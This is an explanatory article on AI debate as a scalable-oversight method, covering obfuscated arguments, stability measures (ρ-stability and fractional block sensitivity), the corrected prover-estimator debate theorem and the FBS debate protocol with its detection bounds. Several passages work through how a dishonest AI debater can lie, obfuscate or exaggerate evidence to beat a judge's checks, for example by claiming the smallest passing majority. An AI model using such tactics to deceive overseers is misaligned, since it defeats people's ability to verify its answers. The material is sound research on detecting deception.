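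Alice can save work by writing only the short version and expanding whichever step Bob disputes, provided Bob can tell which step is wrong. If the short version has 1,000 steps, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person could judge, she writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. But the short version may contain questions that neither debater can answer. If Alice gets exactly one of them wrong, Bob has to expand all 1,000 steps to be sure of finding it.

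### Proposed replies

In the discussion of the 2020 post, one reader suggested that Bob respond to an obfuscated argument by starting a debate about whether it is obfuscated. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but Bob may be unable to defend his suspicion. For example, a physicist who has solved many problems may feel that one approach is messy and another is clean. This feeling can be good evidence even if the physicist can't split it into claims for a judge. Barnes and Christiano argue more generally that experts can be justifiably 90% confident far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument that lets a layperson verify each step and reach the same confidence. They looked to methods other than debate for checking knowledge that a model has picked up from patterns in data.

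A judge who distrusts arguments because of their form could also reject honest ones. Obfuscated arguments are long, need every step to be right, and don't follow the reasoning that led the debater to the answer, but Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments can have all of these features. An honest debater may have reached the answer by intuition, and then has to replace the intuition with a longer argument that the judge can follow. They expanded two honest physics arguments less than halfway, and each tree already had around 30 nodes. The debaters' largest disagreement at any leaf was about whether a claim was almost certain or 96% likely. The judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable.

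Another reader asked why the judge couldn't verify every step of the honest argument in the example about prime factors. This seems a good answer to that example, which Barnes and Christiano themselves didn't expect to defeat debate in practice. The proof that a primality test works is much easier than factoring the number, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is real evidence that there is none, though Barnes and Christiano also point out that people have believed some incorrect proofs for years. The physics arguments have no such difference in difficulty.

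Another suggestion was for both debaters to write detailed arguments in advance, in language the judge understands, and then quote passages from each other. Bob could quote an unsupported statement, and Alice would have to produce the sentences that support it. According to the reply, this works and is close to how people would probably run debates in practice. But it takes time proportional to the length of the argument, a limit it shares with doubly-efficient debate, so it can't help with an argument too long to write down.

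*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way for Bob to test whether Alice can answer the questions she claims she can. In the primality example, he multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether certain intervals contain a factor of the product. He knows the answers, so he can expose a false one. This works only if Bob can make up questions with known answers that Alice can't distinguish from the real ones.

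For some problems Bob can't do this, because making up an example together with its solution is itself hard. One such problem is finding an input for which a cryptographic hash function, a function designed to be hard to run backwards, gives an output of a required form. A commenter pointed out that even with factoring, the fresh copy of Alice could say that she doesn't know. That would count against her original claim only if Bob could show that the two problems were similarly difficult, and the person replying conceded that nobody knew how to formalise this.

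Another commenter on that post suggested identifying when obfuscation is possible. An obfuscated argument has to spread a small chance of error over many leaves, which is easy with prime factors but may be provably difficult for other subjects. According to the reply, weaker forms are common, for instance when Alice has to find the best option and offers the best she has found so far. In most such cases, Bob can win by spending more computing time to find a better one. Factoring is different because there is a wide gap between knowing nothing and having a factor, so Bob has no partial progress to show. A solution along these lines would have to prove that such gaps occur only alongside extra structure that Bob can exploit.

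## Stability: how much error in the evidence a conclusion can absorb

If it takes many errors to overturn the conclusion, as in the caffeine example, Bob has a good chance of finding one by checking at random, even when nobody can locate them.

Li and colleagues give an example from social science. Alice's research paper relies on a statistical modelling assumption, and everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most published studies on it are both correct and in favour of it. Suppose there are 99 such studies, so she needs 50. Alice says that 66 support her. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 really do, so she has misreported at least 17 of the 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17/66 chance, about 26%, of picking a misreported one. He doesn't need to know which studies are weak, and he can ignore the other 33 because any mistake there would only add to Alice's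 support.

If Alice says 50 studies support her, a single misreported study may overturn her conclusion, in which case Bob's chance of picking that study falls to 1/50.

| Studies that Alice says support her | Misreported studies needed to overturn the conclusion | Bob's chance of finding one in a single random check |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2.0% |
| 51 | 2 | 3.9% |
| 55 | 6 | 10.9% |
| 66 | 17 | 25.8% |
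| 80 | 31 | 38.8% |
| 99 | 50 | 50.5% |

A dishonest Alice therefore does best by claiming the smallest possible majority. Li and colleagues respond by letting Bob reject arguments that are too sensitive to small errors. This requires a measure of sensitivity that works for any aggregator.

### ρ-stability

Suppose a random process reverses some of Alice's answers to the sub-claims, and each answer has a chance of at most ε of being reversed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the argument ρ-stable if, for every such process, the conclusion that the aggregator draws from the answers changes with probability at most ρε.

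The limit ε applies to each sub-claim separately. The process may reverse answers independently, in groups or all at once.

For the 66 studies, the smallest possible ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. Changing the conclusion requires at least 17 reversals. If ε = 1%, the process makes at most 66 × 1% = 0.66 reversals on average, so it can change the conclusion with probability at most 0.66/17, or about 3.9%. One process that reaches this limit arranges the 66 studies in a circle and, with probability 0.66/17, reverses 17 neighbouring studies, starting from a random place. Each study belongs to 17 of the 66 possible runs, so its chance of reversal is exactly 1%.

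If there are 50 supporting studies and a process reverses a random one half of the time, each study again has only a 1% chance of reversal. But the conclusion now changes with probability 50%, and ρ is 50.

### Fractional block sensitivity

Li and colleagues reach the same number through query complexity, the study of how many bits of an input an algorithm must read to compute a function. They begin with sensitive blocks, sets of answers that change the conclusion if all of them are reversed. Among the 66 studies, any 17 form a sensitive block.

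One simple measure of sensitivity is the number of sensitive blocks that fit side by side without overlapping. The 66 studies have room for three blocks of 17, with 15 studies left over. Fractional block sensitivity (FBS) also makes use of the leftovers, by letting blocks overlap and giving each block B a weight w_B. It is the solution to a linear program, a problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under linear constraints:

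maximise Σ_B w_B,

subject to w_B ≥ 0 for every sensitive block B, and Σ_{B∋i} w_B ≤ 1 for every sub-claim i.

The second constraint means that the blocks containing any one sub-claim have a total weight of at most 1. On the circle of 66 studies, each run of 17 neighbouring studies can have weight 1/17. Every study is in 17 runs, so the runs containing it have a total weight of exactly 1, and all 66 runs together have a total weight of 66/17.

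Every linear program has a partner, called its dual. This one puts weights t_i on the sub-claims instead of the blocks:

minimise Σ_i t_i,

subject to t_i ≥ 0 for every sub-claim i, and Σ_{i∈B} t_i ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

For the same studies, Bob can give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 a weight of zero. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 of the 66, so it has a weight of at least 1, and the total is again 66/17. This agreement proves that both solutions are the best possible, because for any permitted weights

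Σ_B w_B ≤ Σ_B w_B Σ_{i∈B} t_i = Σ_i t_i Σ_{B∋i} w_B ≤ Σ_i t_i.

The duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that the two optimal values agree for every aggregator.

Bob picks sub-claim i with probability t_i/ρ, where t_i is its dual weight and ρ is the total weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she misreported form a sensitive block, because correcting all of them would give the right conclusion. That block has a weight of at least 1, so Bob picks one of its members with probability at least 1/ρ. He can compute the weights from the aggregator and Alice's answers, without knowing the truth about any sub-claim.

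If Alice claims that all n parts of an AND are true, each part is a sensitive block by itself. Every part then has weight 1 and ρ is n, so Bob picks uniformly at random and does no better than the blind search. If she claims that only one part of an OR is true, that part is the only sensitive block. It gets all the weight, ρ is 1, and Bob checks it with certainty. If she claims that all n parts of the OR are false, any one of them could be the mistake, and ρ is n again.

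The weights matter most when some sub-claims are more important than others. Suppose a finding stands if its data are genuine and at least two of three replications succeeded, and Alice says all four claims are true. Fake data alone would overturn the finding, as would two failed replications. The best weights are 1 for the data and 1/2 for each replication, so ρ is 2.5. Bob checks the data 40% of the time and each replication 20%. If the finding is false, he has at least a 40% chance of picking a false claim, whether the data are fake or two replications failed. Choosing uniformly would give him only a 25% chance if the data were the only problem.

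Li and colleagues point out that a robustness condition in Chen and colleagues' earlier work on interactive proofs corresponds to the special case of equal weights.

### Why the two measures agree

The linear program and the definition of ρ-stability differ only in scale. Suppose a random process reverses each answer with probability at most ε, and let P(B) be the probability that it reverses exactly the answers in B. The weights w_B = P(B)/ε satisfy the constraints of the linear program, because the sets containing any given sub-claim i have total probability at most ε. The probability that the conclusion changes is the sum of P(B) over the sensitive blocks, so it is at most ε times the FBS.

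Conversely, an optimal set of weights defines a process that reverses block B with probability ε·w_B and otherwise changes nothing. This process changes the conclusion with probability exactly ε times the FBS, as long as that product is at most 1. An argument's FBS is therefore the smallest ρ for which the argument is ρ-stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state this equivalence in the revised version of their work, and Li and colleagues build their protocol on it.

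ρ also has a meaning in terms of proofs. A certificate is a set of sub-claims whose answers are enough to settle the conclusion. In the case of the 66 studies, Bob would have to confirm 50 of them to be certain that Alice is right. Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2018), in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures*, call the minimum in the dual program the fractional certificate complexity, which is 66/17 here instead of 50.

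They also prove that it is within a constant factor of randomised certificate complexity, which Aaronson defined in 2008. Randomised certificate complexity is roughly the number of checks a randomised verifier needs to expose a false conclusion at least half the time, without ever rejecting correct answers. With 66 supporting studies, three independent random checks are enough to find an error at least 59% of the time. With 50 supporting studies, the verifier needs 35 checks to find an error at least half the time.

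Bob may need to check far more studies to be certain of an answer than to have a good chance of detecting a lie. If Alice says that all n studies support her, certainty requires confirming more than half of them, however large n is, while the fractional measure ρ stays below 2. The gap is bounded when each measure is taken at its worst over all the answers Alice might give. Gilmer and colleagues show that the certificate size can then grow as fast as the square of ρ, and earlier results rule out anything faster. For a majority vote over 99 studies, the worst case is 50 supporting studies, where both measures are 50. Bob benefits from judging the answers Alice actually gives, because they may be much easier to check than the worst case for the same rule.

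### The 2026 correction

The first version of the prover-estimator debate paper, from June 2025, defined stability differently. It took the sub-claims in order and limited how far the probability of each could shift, given any answers to the earlier ones. For the 66 studies, this means that even after 16 have turned out to be wrong, the next one still has at most an ε chance of being wrong, so errors are unlikely to occur together.

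In their July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the main theorem of the earlier version was wrong because that version defined stability with conditional probabilities when it should have used marginal ones. A sub-claim's marginal probability of being wrong is its overall chance of being wrong, averaged over all possible outcomes for the other sub-claims. The ε in the definition of ρ-stability above limits this marginal probability.

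An argument can look extremely safe under the old definition but only moderately safe under the new one. Under the old definition, each of the 66 studies has at most a 1% chance of being wrong whatever happened to the earlier ones, and the chance that 17 are wrong is less than one in 10^18. Under the new definition, the 1% limit applies only to marginal probabilities, and that chance can be as high as 3.9%.

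Older accounts can be recognised by values of ρ below 1, which the earlier version required. Its main theorem used 1/2. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a forum post that presented the protocol, gives the example of Bob, who believes each sub-claim with 90% probability and should then believe the main claim with about 95%, halving the chance of error. Under the marginal definition, no aggregator can guarantee this halving, because the errors in the evidence may all occur in the same 10% of cases. The smallest ρ is always at least 1, except in the trivial case where no set of errors could change the conclusion.

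The comments on the forum post also refer to the old definition. The FBS of Li and colleagues corresponds to the new one.

### When pieces of evidence fail together

The 2025 version also included a theorem on how to make arguments stable by adding evidence. For every question to the judge, Alice had to find several other questions that bore on the same fact. Each had to be very likely to give the right answer, whatever the answers to the others. A majority vote among them then replaced the original question.

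The construction repeated these votes at every level of the tree, following von Neumann's method for building reliable circuits from unreliable components. With κ copies in each vote and d levels, it needed κ^d independent pieces of evidence for each original question, so five copies and six levels would require 15,625.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues warned that nobody could establish this independence by asking the judge more questions. The forum post contains the same doubt on a smaller scale, about whether a person given three pieces of evidence for a claim could accurately say if they are independent.

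*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a post whose author says no specialist has checked it, describes what happens when errors in the evidence are correlated. Suppose 99 pieces of evidence each have a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that a majority is wrong is about 3 in 10^72. Now suppose all 99 rely on the same hidden assumption, which fails 1% of the time and makes every piece wrong at once. Each piece is as reliable as before, so examining the pieces one at a time reveals no difference. But the majority is now wrong 1% of the time, and adding more evidence that relies on the same assumption doesn't help.

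Weaker correlation also limits how much more evidence helps. According to the post, if the errors of any two pieces have a correlation of only 0.01, even billions of pieces carry no more weight than 100 independent ones, as measured by the variance of their average. The post's proposed safeguard is to estimate the correlation from many past debates and not rely on a vote when the resulting bound on its error is too high. This requires a long record, which a dishonest debater could keep clean until an important question came up.

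These calculations are consistent with the old theorem, which assumed independence, but they show how much it depended on that assumption. In most of the 2025 analysis, a lack of stability could make an honest Alice lose, but it didn't help a dishonest one. In the voting construction, however, the judge accepts the result of a vote in place of the original answer, so correlated errors could lead the judge to accept a false conclusion. This made the independence of the evidence a safety requirement. The 2026 revision drops the theorem.

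The post's example doesn't affect the revised definition of stability, because ρ already allows for every way in which errors can occur together. For 99 studies that all support Alice, ρ is 99/50, or 1.98. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong at most 1.98% of the time, however the errors are correlated. It reaches that limit when a random set of 50 studies fails together 1.98% of the time. The majority is then wrong almost twice as often as under the hidden assumption that the post presents as the worst case, where all 99 studies fail together. Overturning the vote takes only 50 failures, so the other 49 use up probability that could have overturned it on other occasions.

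When errors can be correlated, adding studies doesn't reduce the worst-case chance of error. For a unanimous vote, ρ is 1 with one study, 1.5 with three and 1.98 with 99. But voting lets Alice divide a claim into a very large number of parts while keeping ρ below 2, whereas with AND, ρ would equal the number of parts.

Correlated errors can make Bob's task easier. If all 66 supporting studies rely on the same fabricated data set, all 66 of Alice's sub-claims are false, so Bob can expose her by picking any of them. Alice is safest when she has misreported only 17 studies. Bob's advantage assumes that the judge can recognise the fabricated data when asked about a single study. A judge who is fooled by the data would wrongly side with Alice, and stability does not prevent this.

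### Which arguments are stable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect to find stable arguments in empirical and legal reasoning, but not in mathematical proofs. Scientists who combine studies already check for stability with a sensitivity analysis, in which they leave out one study at a time and see how much the overall result changes. For software, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice supply many tests, so that together they make it likely the program works even if Bob doubts any one of them. Li and colleagues think it reasonable to distrust an argument that depends on vague human judgments at every step and would fail if one of them were wrong.

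Legal arguments probably combine both kinds of step. Suppose a claim for damages requires proof of a duty, a breach and a loss, and the court decides each point by a majority of five pieces of evidence, all of which favour the claimant. Three pieces have to fail to overturn a point, so ρ is 5/3 at that step. At the step that joins the three points, ρ is 3, because the claim fails if any of them does. The stability of the whole argument depends on how many steps of each kind it has.

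A proof normally needs every step to be correct, so if Alice divides one into 1,000 steps at once, ρ is 1,000 and Bob's weights are no better than a blind guess.

Barnes, who described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, praised the technical work in a comment on the forum post. But she didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She said the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original account. She also doubted whether honest debaters can usually find an argument that is both stable and compact, with few levels and leaves. She thought counterexamples were easy to find, such as Christiano's case of a model that learns to translate without ever seeing a translation, but said they may be relatively rare. She added that the honest debaters in her own experiments may have used the wrong tactics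 and could have drawn more on independent lines of evidence.

Irving agreed with this assessment, and the forum post says the work doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. He wants more experiments with people, and data sets designed to provoke obfuscated arguments, because he thinks most experiments since 2020 have been too small to detect the problem.

Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, asked whether Barnes held her view because she had always seen this as a problem for honest debaters with correct answers, and Barnes said yes. Her original question was how to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones. One answer is to require stability, accepting the stable arguments and giving up on the rest. The loss depends on how many true conclusions have only unstable arguments, which nobody in the discussion estimated.

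When another commenter asked which claims might lack a stable argument, Barnes replied that stability and compactness trade off against each other. To her, the important question is how quickly the judge gains evidence about which debater is dishonest while exploring the tree. She also thought the definition was very strict because it required a claim to have a smaller chance of error than its least certain sub-claim, which ruled out any argument in which errors can add up, including proofs. Her description fits the 2025 definition. The revised one allows ρ to be greater than 1, so an AND of three parts is acceptable if the debaters accept ρ = 3. It no longer excludes long proofs, but checking their steps at random still has no advantage over examining every step.

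Irving's reply added a third requirement to stability and compactness, which is that Alice must know how to answer the sub-claims correctly. Without this requirement, stability would be easy to achieve in theory, because algebraic techniques can re-encode a problem so that there is always plenty of independent evidence about the answer. Voting could then make the argument stable, but Alice might have no way to work out the values needed to answer the new sub-claims.

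Barnes also hopes to find a protocol that takes account of what the debaters understand. Mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is correct, because they have concepts that summarise many small steps. If there were a mistake in a long proof, they would know which branch to search. Because ρ depends only on the aggregator and Alice's answers, it is the same for a proof that both debaters understand and an obfuscated argument of the same shape that neither can follow. A stability requirement would therefore accept both or reject both, whereas the protocol Barnes has in mind would accept only the proof.

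Pfau suggested a way to find out how often stable arguments exist. The debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem, the judge doesn't, and the question is whether the proof uses some other theorem. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics won't show which proof is in the book. The honest debater has to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau said he didn't know what independent evidence for such a claim would look like.

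## Random checking weighted by sensitivity, and how many debates it takes

A stability requirement helps the judge only if the rules of the debate enforce it. In October 2026, Li and colleagues proposed FBS debate, a protocol that enforces one. At every step of Alice's argument, Bob solves a linear program to find out whether the step is too sensitive to accept and, if it isn't, how often he should check each part of it.

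### One debate, move by move

Before the debate, all parties agree on the aggregator, the number of levels d, and a limit ρ on the sensitivity of any step. Alice then answers the original question yes or no. Every level has the same four moves:

1. Alice breaks the current claim into sub-claims and answers each of them.
2. The aggregator combines her answers. If the result differs from the answer she gave to the current claim, she loses.
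3. Bob computes the fractional block sensitivity of the step from the aggregator and Alice's answers. If it is above ρ, she loses.
4. Bob draws one sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight in the linear program. That sub-claim becomes the current claim.

After d levels, the current claim is a leaf. The judge answers it, and Alice wins if her answer is the same.

Suppose there are two levels, the limit is 4, and Alice again claims that 66 of 99 studies support her statistical assumption. That is a majority, so her answers are consistent. The sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9, just under the limit. Bob draws one of the 66 studies uniformly at random.

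Alice has to defend the finding of the study he draws. As in the earlier example, the finding stands if the data are genuine and at least two of the three replications succeeded. She says yes to all four sub-claims. The sensitivity of 2.5 is within the limit. Bob picks the data 40% of the time and one of the replications otherwise, and the judge checks the sub-claim he picks.

If the assumption is unjustified because 17 of the 66 studies used fabricated data, Bob has a 17/66 chance of drawing one of those studies and then a 40% chance of drawing its data. Alice therefore loses about 10% of such debates, even if nobody suspects any particular study.

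A dishonest Bob might call a stable argument too sensitive in order to win at once. The other parties can use the linear program to check his claim. If the argument is too sensitive, he can list sensitive blocks and weights that satisfy the constraints and add up to more than ρ. For example, if Alice claims the support of only 50 of the 99 studies, he can list those 50 as separate blocks with a weight of 1 each. Anyone can then run the aggregator to confirm that reversing any one of them overturns her conclusion. Bob never needs to list more than q blocks, where q is the number of sub-claims.

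### Why a false answer loses at a guaranteed rate

Li and colleagues prove that if Alice gives a false answer at the root, she loses each debate with probability at least ρ^(−d), whatever she does afterwards. They prove this one level at a time. Suppose her answer to the current claim is false and she passes both checks. Let F be the set of sub-claims she answered falsely, and let t_i be the weight of sub-claim i.

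**F contains at least one sub-claim.** A false answer can't pass the consistency check unless at least one answer beneath it is also false.

**F is a sensitive block.** The sub-claims are yes-or-no questions, so reversing her answers in F makes them all correct. The aggregator then returns the opposite of her answer to the current claim.

**Bob draws from F with probability at least 1/ρ.** Every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1, and the sensitivity check has established that all the weights together come to at most ρ. So

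P(Bob draws from F) = Σ_{i∈F} t_i / Σ_i t_i ≥ 1/ρ.

When Bob draws from F, the debate moves to a sub-claim that Alice has also answered falsely, and the same argument applies to it. Over d levels, the probability that every draw lands on a false answer is at least

(1/ρ) × (1/ρ) × … × (1/ρ) = ρ^(−d).

The last of these false answers is at a leaf, where it contradicts the judge. Alice can also lose sooner by failing a check on the way down, which can only raise her overall chance of losing.

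Multiplying the probabilities is valid even though Alice writes each set of sub-claims after seeing Bob's earlier choices. The bound of 1/ρ holds whatever has happened so far in the debate, so she can't lower it by adapting her next step. Knowing Bob's weights doesn't help her either, because every set of errors large enough to support her false answer has a weight of at least 1. If she knew the result of the draw in advance, however, she could answer the sub-claim Bob will draw truthfully and put her errors elsewhere. The protocol therefore depends on Alice committing to her answers before Bob draws, and on random numbers that she can't predict.

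The bound can't be improved for this way of drawing. If Alice claims 66 of 99 at every level and misreports exactly 17 wherever her answer is false, she loses with probability exactly (17/66)^d. In the two-level example, the limit of 4 guarantees only a 1/16 (about 6%) chance of detection. The actual probability was higher because neither step reached the limit.

Bob's draw has a forerunner in query complexity. In *Quantum Certificate Complexity*, Aaronson defined a verifier that reads each bit of an input with its own fixed probability and rejects if any bit differs from the expected one. Gilmer and colleagues built such a verifier by using the dual weights as the probabilities. For the 66 studies, it would check each with probability 1/17, or just under four on average. If 17 studies were misreported, it would find at least one of them about 64% of the time. FBS debate draws only one sub-claim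 because each one needs a further debate beneath it, and following four at every level would multiply the work.

In the 2018 protocol, Bob needed opinions about sub-claims, but here he only has to understand how the answers combine. If the aggregator is simple, an ordinary computer program with a source of random numbers could replace him.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, at least one of them truthful. In their method, a verifier instead questions a single AI about a computation that uses human judgments, and compares a few of the judgments the AI reports with real ones. This works when errors in a small fraction ε of the judgments would not change the result, and the number of comparisons grows roughly as 1/ε. They also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method can work for every computation,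 because a verifier would have to check every judgment if the result depended on all of them.

FBS debate addresses the objection about equal ability differently, by giving Bob very little to do. It also lets Alice write her argument as the debate goes along, whereas the method of Chen and colleagues requires a description of the whole computation at the start.

### When an honest Alice always wins

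Detecting false answers is easy if true ones lose too. Li and colleagues therefore also prove completeness, which here means that an honest Alice wins every debate, with no probability of failure, as long as some decomposition tree for the question satisfies three conditions:

- Alice can work out the sub-claims under any claim in the tree.
- She can answer every claim in the tree correctly.
- With the correct answers filled in, the sensitivity of every step is at most ρ.

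Her strategy is to use this tree and answer truthfully throughout. The aggregator returns the correct answer when the sub-answers are correct, so she passes every consistency check. She passes every sensitivity check because of the third condition. At the leaf, her answer is correct and the judge agrees. This holds whichever sub-claims Bob chooses, so he can't beat her by ignoring the weights and searching for the weakest part of her argument.

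If producing a set of q sub-claims takes time T_D and answering each one takes time T, her work in a debate with d levels is proportional to d × (T_D + q × T). With 99 sub-claims at each of three levels, she answers 297 of them, though the tree has 970,299 leaves. If each answer takes Q queries to the oracle, she needs on the order of d × q × Q queries. A model's predictions can replace the oracle's answers, so the queries don't use up the judge's time.

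Alice needs only one suitable tree, even if other arguments for the same answer are less stable. But every step in the tree she uses must meet the conditions. If any step is unstable, she loses whenever Bob's draws lead to it, even though everything she has said is true.

### Honesty as a dominant strategy

In game theory, a strategy is dominant if it does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other player does. Li and colleagues say that following the protocol honestly is dominant for both debaters. For Alice, this follows directly from completeness. When a question has a tree that meets the three conditions, telling the truth wins with certainty, so no other strategy can do better.

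The term needs qualifying for Bob. If Alice is honest, he loses whatever he does. If she isn't, the weighted draw gives him a chance of at least ρ^(−d) of winning a single debate, even if he knows nothing about where the flaw is. But if he knew which study was fabricated, he would do better to choose it. The description by Li and colleagues fits him better after many debates on the same question, when following the protocol almost certainly exposes a false answer and he has little to gain by any other method.

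This result is still stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol in which Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's sub-claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse that protocol as a Stackelberg game, where one player commits to a strategy and the other then finds the best reply. Bob has a good reply to each of Alice's dishonest strategies, but it can depend on her strategy in complicated ways, so he may have to learn a new one if she changes how she lies. In FBS debate, he uses the same rule against every Alice, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable.

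The guarantee also holds for each question separately. The soundness result for prover-estimator debate is an average over a distribution of questions, so a small fraction of false answers could go undetected. Suppose Alice answers truthfully except on one question in a million, about a particular company's accounts. Lying on that question hardly changes her average score, so a guarantee about averages may allow it. The only randomness in the proof for FBS debate is in Bob's draws, so Alice still loses each debate on that question with probability at least ρ^(−d).

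Training may not find the honest strategy. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out that a winning strategy can exist without the debaters being able to learn it. Most theory assumes that the debaters know how the judge decides, but in this model they know only a range of possible judges and receive one verdict on each new question. Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which debaters who compete can't learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

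Their model covers debate in general and doesn't include FBS debate's sensitivity check or weighted draw. The concern still applies to FBS debate, because the difference in reward can be small. With ρ = 66/17 and three levels, an honest Alice wins every debate and a dishonest one may win 98.3% of them. If a trainer runs one debate per question, Alice has only a weak incentive to be honest, even though honesty is her dominant strategy.

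### From a detection rate to a number of debates

The detection rate also determines how many debates a judge needs for a given level of confidence. If Alice survives one debate with probability at most 1 − ρ^(−d), she survives N debates on the same question with probability at most

(1 − ρ^(−d))^N ≤ e^(−N/ρ^d).

To bring this down to a chosen value δ, it is enough to run

N = ρ^d × ln(1/δ)

debates, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 99% chance of catching her, δ is 0.01 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.6.

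In a tree with three levels and 99 sub-claims under each claim, ρ^d is (66/17)³, or about 58.5, if every step is a majority vote in which Alice claims 66. If every step is an AND, ρ is 99 and ρ^d is 970,299, the number of leaves. The table gives the number of debates that guarantees each chance of catching a dishonest Alice at least once. These numbers are calculated from the theorem and assume a judge who makes no mistakes.

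| Chance of catching Alice | Majority, 66 of 99 claimed | AND over 99 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | about 670,000 |
| 90% | 134 | about 2.2 million |
| 95% | 174 | about 2.9 million |
| 99% | 268 | about 4.5 million |
| 99.9% | 401 | about 6.7 million |

The simple formula gives 270 debates instead of 268 for 99% detection, because e^(−N/ρ^d) is slightly larger than the exact probability of a miss. The first 134 debates give about a 90% chance of detecting a lie, and each further 134 or so cut the chance of missing it tenfold. Li and colleagues state the count as O(ρ^d log n) for an n-bit question, which is enough for the chance of a miss to shrink as a power of 1/n. For a 1,000-bit question and a one-in-a-million chance of a miss, the majority tree needs about 800 debates.

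The unequal weights account for part of the saving. If Bob drew from all 99 studies equally, he would waste a third of his draws on studies that Alice doesn't rely on, and his chance at each level would fall from 17/66 to 17/99. Catching her with 99% probability would then take about 908 debates.

The judge checks one leaf per debate, so the 268 debates need 268 judgments instead of 970,299. Alice writes 297 answers per debate, or about 80,000 in total. If she wrote out the whole tree, as in doubly-efficient debate, she would write 980,200 answers, but the judge would check only one claim. FBS debate therefore takes more of the judge's time than doubly-efficient debate, but Alice writes only about a twelfth as many answers.

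Alice may study earlier debates and rewrite her argument between them, but this doesn't help her, for the same reason that adapting within a debate doesn't. As long as Bob's draws are fresh each time, the bound applies to the next debate whatever happened in the previous ones. If she defended the same false answer in 268 debates, with a different tree in each, her chance of surviving them all would still be below 1%.

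### How to read a win or a loss

A judge usually has some prior opinion about whether Alice is honest, and Bayes' rule says how each debate should change it. Suppose that an honest Alice would have had a tree meeting the three conditions, and would have used it. She then survives every debate, while a dishonest Alice survives with probability at most 1 − ρ^(−d). Each survived debate therefore multiplies the odds that she is dishonest by at most 1 − ρ^(−d), and after N of them

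odds of dishonesty ≤ prior odds × (1 − ρ^(−d))^N.

With the majority tree above, each debate Alice survives multiplies the odds that she is dishonest by at most 0.983. After 100 debates, the combined factor is at most 0.178, so if the judge began with even odds, the probability that she is dishonest is at most about 15%. After 268 debates, it is at most about 1%. For a judge who began at 90%, the probability after 100 debates could still be as high as about 62%, and for one who began at 10%, it would be at most about 2%.

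With an AND over 99 parts at each of the three levels, 100 survived debates lower the bound only from 50% to 49.997%.

A single loss is far more informative. Under the same assumptions, an honest Alice never loses, so one loss proves that she is dishonest, even if she wins 99 other debates. The judge can stop at the first loss, which comes within 59 debates on average if she is lying and the sensitivities are those of the majority tree.

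That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about stable trees. Suppose that 10% of honest Alices have no stable argument and lose at the sensitivity check, while a dishonest Alice loses at the minimum rate of 1.7%. A judge who starts from even odds and learns only that Alice lost one debate should then put the probability that she is dishonest at 1.7/(1.7 + 10), or about 15%.

The remedy is to record why Alice lost. Failing the sensitivity check shows only that her argument was too sensitive, which can happen even if all her answers are correct. Losing at a leaf shows that she gave a false answer to a question the judge can settle. Even then, her original answer may be true, because she may have exaggerated the evidence for it.

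### What the protocol costs

Bob has to solve a linear program at every level, with one unknown for each sub-claim and one constraint for each sensitive block. With q sub-claims, there can be up to 2^q − 1 blocks. For the 66 studies, more than 10^15 sets of 17 would overturn the majority. Bob can skip nearly all of this work because the studies play identical roles in the vote, which makes equal weights optimal. For an irregular rule with 20 sub-claims, he might have to test about a million sets of reversals.

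Li and colleagues call Bob's strategy efficiently computable but don't give a running time for it. Their claim is reasonable for the simple aggregators they have in mind. For an arbitrary aggregator, even deciding whether any set of reversals would change the conclusion amounts to the satisfiability problem, which has no known method that is always fast. A trainer would therefore have to choose aggregators for which Bob's strategy can be computed efficiently.

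The harm to honest debaters may matter more. Suppose the limit is 4 and 60 of the 99 studies really do support the assumption. The conclusion is true by a comfortable margin, but its sensitivity is 60/11, or about 5.5, so Alice loses at once if she reports the 60 studies truthfully. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the equivalent restriction in their protocol as erring on the side of safety, and they note that training would push Alice towards a stable argument if she can find one. Sometimes she can, perhaps by dividing the question differently or dropping a step that depends on a single weak claim.

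If she can't, she does better by exaggerating. Suppose the judge can check each study directly, so there is only one level. Alice can claim 66 studies, the smallest number that satisfies the limit, instead of the accurate 60. Six of her answers are now false, and Bob finds one of them with probability 6/66, so she wins about 91% of the time, whereas she would never win with the accurate number. Honesty is not a dominant strategy for this question, even though her conclusion is correct. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because no tree meets its third condition.

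The problem is worse for close questions. If 50 studies support the assumption and Alice claims that 66 do, she has told 16 lies and loses 24% of her debates. If only 49 support it, the same claim contains 17 lies and she loses 26%. Her win rate is almost the same in both cases, even though the conclusion is true only in the first.

Raising the limit extends the guarantee to more honest arguments. With a limit of 10, Alice can truthfully rely on a majority as small as 55 of 99, and the 60 studies pass easily. Li and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between allowing sensitive arguments and the computation needed to verify them. Over three levels, 293 debates guarantee 99% detection when the limit is 4, and raising the limit to 10 increases that number to about 4,600.

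## How the width, depth and size of an argument change the count

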